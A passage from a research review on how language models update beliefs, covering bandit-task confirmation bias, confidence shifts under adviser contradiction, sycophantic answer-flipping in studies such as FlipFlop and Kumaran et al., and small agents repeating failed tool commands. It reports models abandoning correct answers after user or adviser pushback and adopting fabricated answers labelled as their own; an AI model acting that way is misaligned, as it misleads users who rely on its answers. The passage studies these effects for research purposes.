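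The two explanations predict different beliefs at the end of the game. An ideal learner's estimates approach the true payouts, while confirmation bias drives the estimates for the favoured and rejected options apart. Godara therefore proposes adding a new option after the game, with a payout between the values that the two explanations predict for an old option, and seeing which of the two the player prefers. After many plays of a machine that pays 25% of the time, an ideal learner would value it at about 0.25 and a learner with Claude's fitted rates at about 0.78, so only the ideal learner should prefer a new option known to pay half the time.

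### The habit of repeating a choice

Some players may tend to repeat their choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, model this habit with a trace for each option that rises when the player picks the option and fades when the player doesn't, regardless of wins and losses. A player with a strong habit stays with a machine after a loss. A learning rule without a term for habit can fit this behavior only by giving losses little weight, so the fitted learning rates differ even when the player learns equally from wins and losses.

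Sugawara and Katahira demonstrated the problem with simulated players that had equal learning rates and a habit of repeating their choices. Fitting the two-rate rule to these players wrongly indicated that they learned more from results that supported their choices. Conversely, when players learned unequally but had no habit, fitting a rule with a habit and only one learning rate wrongly indicated a habit. A rule with both a habit and two learning rates gave the correct result in each case.

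They then ran the task online with 143 people in each of two versions, one of which also showed the result of the rejected option. The ordinary two-rate rule reproduced the familiar biases. Adding a habit based only on the previous choice reduced them, and adding one based on earlier choices as well removed them. In earlier data, with 20 people per version, the combined rule removed the preference for good results where participants saw only the outcome of their own choice, but a weaker confirmation pattern remained where they saw both outcomes. In data from another experiment, which included risky options and some forced choices, the combined rule left an asymmetry fully intact, but those participants had learned more from bad results than from good ones.

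Researchers who defend the asymmetry reply that it may cause people to repeat choices. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the tendency to repeat choices despite contrary evidence as a prominent consequence of learning more from confirming results. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) reports that a recent meta-analysis found both unequal learning and a separate habit of repeating choices in people. The human asymmetry is therefore probably real, but estimates that leave out the habit will exaggerate it.

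Forgetting is another possible explanation, since a player who forgets the alternatives will also stay with a familiar option for too long. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used a language model to search for rules that predict the choices of 386 people in a task where the best option kept changing. The best rule had one learning rate, and its estimates for unchosen options faded over time. It predicted choices better than a rule with two learning rates.

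The objection about habit is especially strong for Claude. Schubert and colleagues did not include a habit in any of their rules, and language models have an obvious source of one, since they tend to copy text already in the context. The more often Claude has played a machine, the more often that machine appears in its prompt. The other two patterns don't rule out habit. Sugawara and Katahira's simulations produced false pessimism about rejected options from habit alone, and the "someone else" in the prompt played both machines equally often, so copying those plays would have favoured neither machine. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could explain the learning rates. They suggest disabling the parts of a model that respond to worse-than-expected results to see whether its optimism increases.

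### Newer models on the same kind of task

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a game in which a space explorer looks for gold by choosing between two planets. Tasks of this kind are called "bandits", after the slot machine. The researchers ran each version of the game 200 times, with 100 choices per run.

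When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models mostly picked one and stayed with it, whereas people in an earlier experiment had divided their choices about equally. With the least random setting for generating answers, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its choices on a single planet in 97% of runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After a loss, DeepSeek and Gemini switched only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. Staying with one planet didn't reduce their rewards, because the planets were equally good, but the models could have learned that only by trying both. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, all three models found the better one and rarely checked the other again, which would have reduced their rewards only if the reward rates had changed.

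A learner with a very low α⁻ would be expected to ignore losses. But Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate, so they did not test whether the models learned differently from wins and losses. They attribute the behavior to the models learning slowly from all outcomes and almost always choosing the option with the higher current estimated value. When the planets were equal, the estimated learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperature rose to the highest value the fit allowed.

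Even that explanation seems incomplete. If a win counts as 1 and the inverse temperature is at its limit, an agent would choose a planet valued at 0.25 over an unvisited planet valued at zero about 78% of the time. DeepSeek, however, stayed after 97% of its losses. Habit could account for the difference, and Wang and colleagues propose including it in future fits.

### Good and bad news about patients

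In medicine, one model showed the opposite asymmetry. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, use intensive care records to estimate the risk that a patient would need a breathing tube and a ventilator within 24 hours. They then gave it new breathing measurements, which they had altered to show a slight, moderate or strong change for better or worse, and kept the earlier information the same. They did this at 4,545 points in the patients' records.

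| Strength of the new evidence | Rise in estimated risk when the patient worsened | Fall in estimated risk when the patient improved |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 16 points | 12 points |
| Moderate | 31 points | 19 points |
| Strong | 45 points | 26 points |

The estimates nearly always changed in the right direction, and they changed more when the evidence was stronger. Irrelevant new information did not change them. When the researchers divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, the gap between worsening and improvement remained for moderate and strong evidence but reversed for slight evidence.

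It isn't clear that this is a bias towards bad news. Every question asked how likely the patient was to need ventilation, so evidence that the patient was getting worse was also evidence that the event would happen. A model that responded more to evidence for an event than to evidence against it would produce the same figures. Asking for the probability that the patient would *avoid* ventilation would separate the two explanations. Overlooking a deteriorating patient is usually worse than watching a recovering one too closely, which may justify acting early but not misstating the risk. Either way, the result doesn't contradict the casino experiments, because Qwen had not chosen anything, and in the casinos the preference for good results disappeared when someone else chose.

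The same researchers also tested how much an earlier estimate affects the next one. They kept the patient's current data fixed and varied what they told Qwen its previous estimate had been, from 10% to 90%. Moving from the lowest figure to the highest raised the new estimate by 26 points. Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier assessment might reflect information that is no longer in view. But in all eight models tested, estimates made with the model's previous assessment in view were further from the outcome, on average, than estimates made without it. When the researchers warned Qwen that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date, its influence fell only slightly and the average error grew.

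A model that reads its own mistaken estimate may keep part of the mistake, whichever direction the new evidence points. Errors could therefore persist even if the model learns equally from good and bad news.

### Optimistic forecasts

A model can also be optimistic before it receives any feedback. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios, such as someone preparing for an exam. Each model was asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. The score is the stated probability of success minus the probability of success implied by the answer about failure. A model that gives a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing scores +15, because a 45% chance of failing implies a 55% chance of passing.

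Fourteen models had positive scores, from about 4 to 17 points, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −8. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model reported it correctly.

But a model can be labeled "optimistic" without favoring good outcomes. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model that gave a 45% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing would also score +15. A positive score means a model tends to give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes an average probability of 57% and bad outcomes 56%. Cho and Koshiyama themselves describe this as inflation of both estimates, and it looks more like agreement with the question than optimism.

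Training base models into chatbots raised scores by 15 to 41 points in four pairs of Llama models but lowered them by 6 to 16 points in five pairs of Qwen models. Schubert and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 chatbots learned more asymmetrically than their base models may therefore not hold for other model families.

These scores measure forecasts, but a smaller test in the same work measured updates. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of good or bad news to each scenario, for instance that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, or had never run a start-up. Good news raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. Claude Sonnet thus responded more to good news despite its "pessimistic" score. However, the sentences were not matched for strength, and ten years of industry experience may be stronger evidence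 than never having run a start-up.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the clinical researchers measured sycophancy. Cho and Koshiyama came closest, because they wanted to rule it out as an explanation for their scores. They changed "a person" in the scenario to "you" or "your friend", and the scores of the two models they tested moved by less than two points. But "you" in a prompt refers to the model. The user never appeared in the scenarios or expressed a hope or an opinion, so a sycophantic model had nothing to agree with.

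## Confidence in one's own answer and overreaction to contradiction

In the slot-machine tasks, language models seemed to give too little weight to results that counted against their own choices. Kumaran and colleagues found almost the reverse with factual questions, where models lost far more confidence than they should have when an adviser contradicted their answers. Yet the same models became more confident in an answer merely because the prompt showed that they had given it. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. The preprint concentrates on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

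### Hiding a model's first answer from it

In the first of the experiment's two turns, the model chooses between two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the tokens "a" and "b". These were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them to match the model's accuracy on 40,000 other questions, which left an average error of 9 percentage points.

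In the second turn, the prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It then gave the fictional adviser's accuracy and its choice, which agreed with the model's answer, disagreed with it or was also replaced with "xx". The prompt ended with a note that the model could change its answer. Two ways of displaying the answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 versions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

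When "xx" replaces both the answer and the advice, the second prompt contains no new information, so any change of answer must come from chance or small differences in wording. The "Are you sure?" experiment lacked this baseline.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when the answer was visible. With opposing advice, those rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. When its answer was visible and it received no opposing advice, Gemma never changed its answer in 24,000 trials.

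Some of the switching was justified, because many of the advisers were more accurate than Gemma, which got about three quarters of the questions right. A model that was 75% sure of every answer should switch when an adviser with 80%, 90% or 100% accuracy disagrees, and stay when the adviser's accuracy is 50%, 60% or 70%, so it would switch in half of the cases. By this rough standard, Gemma switched too often when its answer was hidden and too rarely when its answer was shown.

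The changes in confidence show both errors more directly. When Gemma could see its first answer, choice-supportive bias raised its confidence by an average of 21 percentage points. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

Part of the gap between those two ratios comes from measuring changes on the probability scale. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and gives an adviser who is right 70% of the time three times the proper weight in log-odds, whether the adviser agrees or disagrees. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence rises to 98% instead of 90%, which is 1.75 times the warranted rise. If the adviser disagrees, it falls to 24% instead of 63%, which is 3.3 times the warranted fall. High confidence has little room to rise, so the ratio for supporting advice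 can't go far above 1.

But the scale doesn't explain the whole gap. Kumaran and colleagues also used harder questions with four options and estimated the effects of advice in log-odds. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice still had nearly twice the effect of equally accurate supporting advice (3.13 against 1.66).

A model can also look hypersensitive to criticism because it discounts its earlier confidence, but this is unlikely to explain Gemma's behavior. When Gemma could not see its earlier answer and received no advice, its final confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of the right level on average.

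### The confidence at which the model stops yielding

When an adviser that is 70% accurate disagrees, an unbiased model should keep its answer once it is 70% sure of it. Gemma's threshold was much too high. With its first answer hidden, it usually switched unless it was at least 96% sure. The threshold was 92% for a 60% accurate adviser and 77% for a 50% accurate one. Gemma nearly always switched when its confidence was well below these levels, and abruptly became resistant above them. It switched almost every time when advisers were more accurate, so Kumaran and colleagues could not find a threshold for them.

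The 50% adviser is the most revealing case because, on a question with two options, it is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt said so. Its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so multiplying that logarithm by a larger weight changes nothing. Discounting the model's earlier confidence would bring a 70% belief closer to 50% but never below it. Gemma therefore seems to have treated contradiction itself as a reason to switch, even when it contained no information. The layout of the prompt may have contributed, since the first answer was replaced by "xx" and only the adviser's answer was visible.

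### Copying, and whose answer it was

Gemma might have kept its visible answers only because it was copying them. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it performs without error, and sometimes replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. But it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, so the text in the transcript still had some influence. The adviser's endorsement of the wrong answer in a third of those trials may also have contributed.

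Models may also keep a visible answer because they give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there as well as the first answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see it (17.2% of the time, against 33.2% when the answer was hidden). The preprint is inconsistent about whether this effect was smaller than in the main experiment.

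The bias disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Another model's answer should influence Gemma more than its own earlier answer does, because it is new evidence if that model does better than chance. Gemma's own earlier answer adds nothing to what Gemma can work out again.

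Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, show that a model can be more likely to adopt an answer it never gave when the prompt presents that answer as its own. They asked eight models about moral dilemmas, then added a fabricated earlier answer that the model had not favoured. GPT-4o adopted it 91% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, and 17% of the time when the prompt attributed it to another AI. On a smaller set of dilemmas, removing the word "your" from the description cut GPT-4o's rate from 81% to 13%. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.4, which adopted its own supposed answer 13% of the time and another AI's 8%.

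A single false statement about a model's earlier answer can produce a persistent error. When Wang and Koch followed up with an argument for the model's original view, GPT-4o still preferred the fabricated answer in 26% of the cases where it had adopted it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47%.

Labelling an opposing argument as a model's own can also make the model abandon its current answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the share of abandoned answers by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B. Models thus seem to give extra weight to whatever is presented as their own, even when it contradicts their current answer. Choice-supportive bias also appears outside question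 answering. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from psychology and found that they may remember or evaluate options in ways that favour their first choice.

Giving an answer may itself make a model more willing to defend it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answer and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity just after the model answered also predicted the decision far better than activity before it had chosen an answer. This fits the idea that commitment to an answer has an effect beyond that of the evidence for it, although withholding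 an answer is different from dropping it when somebody disagrees.

### The same pattern in other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude task with three other models. They used closer pairs of latitudes for the two OpenAI models so that these also made mistakes. The confidence columns show how far each model's final confidence in its first answer, after opposing advice, was from the level given by Bayes' rule.

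| Model | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer in view | Confidence error, first answer hidden | Confidence error, first answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

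When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 27B's confidence 3.40 times as far as it should have, and GPT-4o's 2.44 times as far. Supporting advice moved their confidence 1.26 and 1.08 times as far as it should have. OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to calculate o1-preview's confidence. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, so Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse it further.

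GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that keeps its answer when left alone but gives it up when contradicted. When it could see its earlier answer and received no advice, it changed that answer only 0.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden. Yet when an adviser disagreed, seeing the answer hardly made GPT-4o less likely to change it. A user who repeated a question would almost always have got the same answer, but would usually have got a different one after mentioning a contrary opinion.

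Seeing their own answer made the two Gemma models too confident and contradiction made them too doubtful, but with both present the biases largely cancelled out, leaving average confidence close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. This matters for sycophancy because a chatbot's first answer is normally in view. Overreaction to contradiction will make a model give in too often only if this effect outweighs the overconfidence from seeing its own answer, as it did in GPT-4o.

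### What advice from a model shows about pleasing users

The adviser in these experiments was another language model, and no user expressed an opinion. The results therefore show that contradiction can make a model update too much even when there is no user to please. The experiments did not test whether a user's objection would have the same effect or a larger one.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that their results do not fit pure sycophancy, which they take to mean giving too much weight to both agreement and disagreement. They add that sycophancy would not explain why seeing its own answer makes a model more confident. But they suggest that RLHF could have taught models to defer too readily to other agents as well as to users. If so, overreaction to an AI adviser would be a side effect of learning to please people. The models may instead have been responding to the user, whose message contained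 the advice and told them they could change their answer. That invitation alone can't explain the overreaction, because it also appeared when the adviser agreed or gave no advice.

Nikeghbal and colleagues also removed the adviser. They presented their arguments with the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", without saying who held that view. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers (17.5%) and Llama 3.1 8B the largest (97.3%), while GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Models evidently abandon correct answers even without social pressure, but these results are weaker evidence of overreaction than the latitude experiment, because a misleading argument can persuade by its content. Models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes, where it is easier to make a plausible case for another option.

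### From "Are you sure?" to matched controls

Researchers measured how models respond to users' doubts well before they could separate the causes. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports the FlipFlop experiment, which comprised 67,640 conversations with ten models. After the model classified something, such as an argument by the fallacy it contained, a simulated user challenged the answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The rate of change depended heavily on the wording of the challenge, and was 23.5% after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" but 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

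Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes were not random. Accuracy still fell because most answers were right to begin with. GPT-4, for example, started with about 88 right answers in every 100. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a nearly threefold difference, but that meant changing fewer than four wrong answers and about nine right ones.

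Small models can be much less selective about when they change an answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pushback, two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14%. This comparison is a little unfair, because any wrong answer counts as a switch away from a right one, while correcting a mistake requires finding one particular answer. Model size also matters, since in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) the two rates became equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrary to the prediction made before the experiment.

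Models sometimes change their answers without any pushback. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that when models were asked to reflect on their answers, with no opposing view presented, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74% on the same benchmark. A test without this control would count much of Qwen3-Plus's instability as giving in to pushback.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 controlled two-turn tests of eleven recent models. Each test continued a transcript containing a question, the model's answer and one line from the user. A matching control left out only the user's line, so the difference in how often the model changed its answer measured that line's effect.

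On 240 moral questions, models that yielded to a user who stated the opposite opinion were not especially likely to yield to one who only questioned the answer (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01). When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge added only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the challenge (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points), and Claude Opus 5 did not yield to either. "Overreaction to contradiction" may therefore be at least two tendencies, one towards a suggested alternative and one away from a challenged answer. The latitude experiment can't separate them, because with only two options, disagreeing with one means endorsing the other.

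Huang and Zhang also asked each question repeatedly to see how settled the model's answer was. The user's opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's answers were divided than when all 21 agreed. This difference is not in itself a bias, because the same shift in log-odds changes more answers when their probability is near 50%. But Claude Sonnet 5 changed even its unanimous answers 17.5 points more often after the user gave an opinion.

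A visible answer affected these newer models much as it had affected GPT-4o. Huang and Zhang showed each model a transcript containing an answer it gave only occasionally when asked afresh. The models switched back to their more common answer only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the transcript. Adding a written justification made them switch back even less often when nobody objected. When the visible answer was the more common one, though, a justification did little to make the models keep it after an objection.

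An objection can help by making the model check its work. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70 to 91% after most of the polite objections. At least 85% of those recalculated replies reached the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, but only Haiku was simply deferring. Gemma's changes in the latitude experiment can't have come from written recalculation, because its reply contained only the final answer.

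### Losing belief in one answer without adopting another

Wang and Koch used moral dilemmas to examine in more detail what happens to a challenged belief. The models rated each dilemma from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second), and the researchers estimated the probability of each rating. They then reminded the model of its most likely rating and presented an argument for a rating on the other side of the scale.

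All eight models lowered the probability of their old rating by more than they raised the probability of the suggested one. On average, GPT-4o lowered the probability of its old rating by 27.8 points and raised that of the suggested rating by 2.9. The figures were 33.5 and 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 37.5 and 18.1 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

The old rating lost more probability than the suggested rating gained, but much of the difference went to ratings in between, so this is not clear evidence of overreaction to criticism. For example, a model that starts at 2 and is given a good argument for 6 might reasonably move to 4. Its old rating then loses nearly all its probability and the suggested rating gains nothing, although the model has moved halfway. The average rating moved towards the suggestion in every model, even when the suggestion was at least four steps away.

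The gap was also smaller, or reversed, when the suggested rating was close to the old one. At a distance of two steps, GPT-5.4 lost 28.9 points of belief in its old rating and gained 46.7 in the suggested one, with part of the gain coming from neighbouring ratings. The unequal losses and gains therefore mostly reflect compromise. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer and the reliability of the arguments is unknown, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how far the models should have moved. These results are compatible with overreaction to contradiction but add little evidence for it.

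### Why slot machines and advice give opposite results

Schubert and colleagues found that Claude learned about a tenth as fast from results that contradicted its choice as from results that supported it. In the latitude experiment, the model gave too much weight to evidence against its choice and about the right weight to evidence for it. Both experiments measured confirmation asymmetry, but the results went in opposite directions.

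Some of the conflict may come from differences in how updating is measured. The latitude experiment compares each update with Bayes' rule, while the slot machine learning rates are estimated by fitting a rule to choices. A habit of repeating choices could also explain those learning rates, but it would not explain the overreaction to contradiction, since a model that sticks with a machine after losing would be expected to stick with an answer after an objection.

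The age of the models does not explain the difference well. Schubert and colleagues mostly tested models from 2023, and Kumaran and colleagues tested later ones. However, Laban and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 dropped 60% of its correct answers when challenged, the second-highest rate among their ten models. Schubert and colleagues named Claude 1.3 in their preprint, and the version they named later is at most a minor version away. The same model, or a close relative, therefore stayed with its choice of slot machine after losses but often abandoned correct answers when challenged. Wang, Ward and Zhang found that more recent models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, also rarely switched after a loss.

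Whether a model can see its earlier choices explains more. In a slot-machine game, the prompt lists every earlier choice, so by the end it may contain dozens of reminders that the model chose a particular machine. In the latitude experiment, the prompt contains at most one reminder, and opposing advice had the greatest effect when there was none. In both lines of research, the bias towards the model's own choice vanished when the prompt attributed that choice to someone else. But this can't be the whole explanation. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost that Gemma got from seeing its own answer, opposing advice still moved its confidence twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o gave in 83.8% of the time even with its answer in view.

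The evidence also differs in form. A loss appears as a number in a list, and the model has to infer what it implies about the machines, whereas an adviser states outright that the other option is correct. Later training could have made this difference important, because human raters can reward a model for deferring to a verbal objection but rarely have occasion to reward it for leaving a slot machine. If so, a base model should overreact less to verbal contradiction than the chatbot made from it. Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models trained without RLHF, and such a comparison would be more informative if both models also played the slot machines.

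An experiment could separate these explanations by making a loss and an objection equally strong evidence. Suppose one of two machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the model has to say which is better. If it plays its chosen machine once and loses, the likelihood ratio for its choice is 3/7, the same as when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. An unbiased model would lose the same amount of confidence in either case. If a model's confidence fell much further after the advice than after the loss, that would show that the form of the evidence matters. Hiding the model's choice, or attributing it to another player, would show how much commitment to that choice contributes. Running the same test on a base model and its chatbot version would show whether later training created the difference.

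## Mistakes that survive correction

Models often repeat a mistake that someone has just pointed out, even though they readily abandon correct answers. There are four possible reasons. A model may copy the mistake from earlier in the conversation, which is still in its context. It may be overconfident in its answer, either from the start or because of choice-supportive bias. It may misinterpret the feedback and change something nobody complained about. Or it may detect the error but be unable to find a better answer.

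Overconfidence is an update bias because the model gives the correction too little weight or its earlier belief too much. Copying is also an update bias, because it makes the mistake more likely than the evidence warrants, but it doesn't necessarily involve treating good and bad news differently. A model that misreads a correction, or can't carry it out, may still weigh evidence well.

Early research mostly asked whether models could correct themselves without outside help. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that they could not do so reliably. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that even commercial models still had less than 65% accuracy in telling correct from incorrect attempts at complex mathematical tasks, and that models which partly located an error struggled to correct it. Later experiments remove the need for models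 to detect their own errors by truthfully telling them that they are wrong.

### Copying a failed command

Gumaan measured how the record of a failed command affects a small model's next command. The measure is the corrective gain:

corrective gain = log *P*(failed command before the attempt) − log *P*(failed command after the recorded failure).

If the record works as intended, the failed command becomes less likely and the gain is positive. The gain is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If a model's chance of writing a command rises from 1% before the attempt to 2.7% afterwards, the gain is −1 nat.

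The main experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings. Gumaan took correct commands and introduced errors typical of small models, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. All six models, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, therefore faced the same mistakes.

The gain was negative in every model and averaged −17.38 nats per command, which means the failed command became about 35 million times as likely. Its starting probability was tiny, however, because repeating a command requires getting every token right. Per token, the gain was −1.03 nats, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely. When Gumaan compared the failed command with the correct one and two other wrong ones, the failed command's share of the four commands' combined probability rose from 6% to 54%.

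With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the models repeated the failed command exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and produced it in none before. The rate varied widely between model families. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the command in 27 to 43% of cases and Qwen2.5-0.5B in 3%, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

Gumaan separated the effect of the command's text from that of the error message by replacing the message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." In the smallest model, the command and this acknowledgement raised the log-probability of repeating the command by 21.69 nats. Restoring the error message added another 2.23, for a total of 23.92. Across the six models, the command's text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made repetition slightly more likely when it should have made it less likely, perhaps because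 it named the tool and the faulty argument again.

The result was different in a second task, where three of the models had to repair short Python programs, with error messages from the real Python interpreter. The gain was again about −1 nat per token, but the error message slightly discouraged repetition. In SmolLM2-360M, the program's text added 71.02 nats and the message subtracted 0.67. Python's messages also quote the faulty line, but one line is a small part of a program, whereas a tool's name and argument make up much of a short command. That may be why the message's content had a visible effect here. When Gumaan replaced the failed program with a description of what had gone wrong, the program became less likely than it had been before the attempt. The models could evidently use information about the failure, but the failed program's text had a larger effect when it was there to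 copy.

Gumaan also replaced the error message in the office task with a report that the same command had succeeded. This made little difference, and five of the six models were slightly *less* likely to repeat the command after the report of success. A good model might also treat the two reports alike, because an agent has no more reason to repeat a command that worked than one that failed. The result therefore doesn't show that these models ignore whether a command succeeded.

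Gumaan found that rewording the error message did little, as expected if copying is the problem. Neither a hint about the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed commands had a detectable effect. Quoting the failed command in the error message made repetition 0.71 nats more likely, and a second failure of the same command made it 3.33 nats more likely. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect, and simply noting that the first attempt had failed worked just as well.

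Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks and counted how many of its failed commands exactly repeated an earlier one. Stopping the repetition did not make the agent more successful.

| What the program did after a failure | Failed commands that were exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the command and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Added an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 24% | 58% |
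| Replaced the command with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Blocked the model from writing the command again | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the attempt and asked again | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt worked worst because greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same context. Blocking the command nearly ended exact repetition but didn't help the model solve any more tasks. With the loop gone, the model still lacked the ability to solve them, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the program needed a command.

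### Mistakes the model would have made anyway

The models would rarely have made most of the errors in the office experiment on their own. Gumaan (2026) therefore looked at likely and unlikely mistakes separately in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*. Eight small models played Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and received feedback from a program when a move was illegal or losing.

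When a model had given the failed move less than a 1% chance, greedy decoding never produced it before the attempt but did so in 22% of cases afterwards. When the model had given it more than a 30% chance, that rate fell from 91% to 38%. The record thus led to some mistakes that the model would not otherwise have made, while reducing those it was already likely to make. An agent's real failures are moves it chose, so the office experiment probably exaggerates the harm done by the usual record.

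The text of the move clearly matters, although Gumaan had not planned this comparison in advance and any change to the prompt could weaken the link between a move's earlier and later probability. Where two failed moves had differed by 1 nat per token before the attempt, they differed by only 0.18 nats after the usual record, which includes the move, and by 0.75 after a description that left it out. Including the move in the prompt seems to pull its probability towards a middling level, whatever that probability was before.

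Evidence from longer tasks also suggests that a record of past actions is useful. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied agents that repeat a tool call and get exactly the same result. They stopped Qwen3-8B at 300 points in its work and either kept or removed the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. Like the likely mistakes in the games, these calls were ones the model had just chosen, though they had not necessarily failed.

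Long-running agents often summarize their history to save space, which can remove records of earlier calls. Qwen3-8B repeated itself at least once in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when it had summaries. Forgetting doesn't explain all of this repetition, since in a quarter of the runs with summaries the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

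Gumaan also used the games to find when in training the copying arises, testing successive versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published it at each stage. The base model already had a corrective gain of −0.52 nats per token. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, brought the largest improvement, to −0.12, which was not distinguishable from zero. At least in this model, preference tuning did not cause the repetition and seems to have reduced it. But the tuned model was slightly more likely to repeat a move after a failure message than after a neutral one, so it had not become better at using negative feedback.

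### Corrections from someone who knows the answer

A message that a column is full gives no information about which move would be better. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues gave models much more informative feedback. They compared a bare statement that the answer was wrong with two kinds of explanation, one written by the model itself after seeing the correct answer and one written by GPT-4.1 mini with the same information. A filter hid the correct answer if an explanation revealed it.

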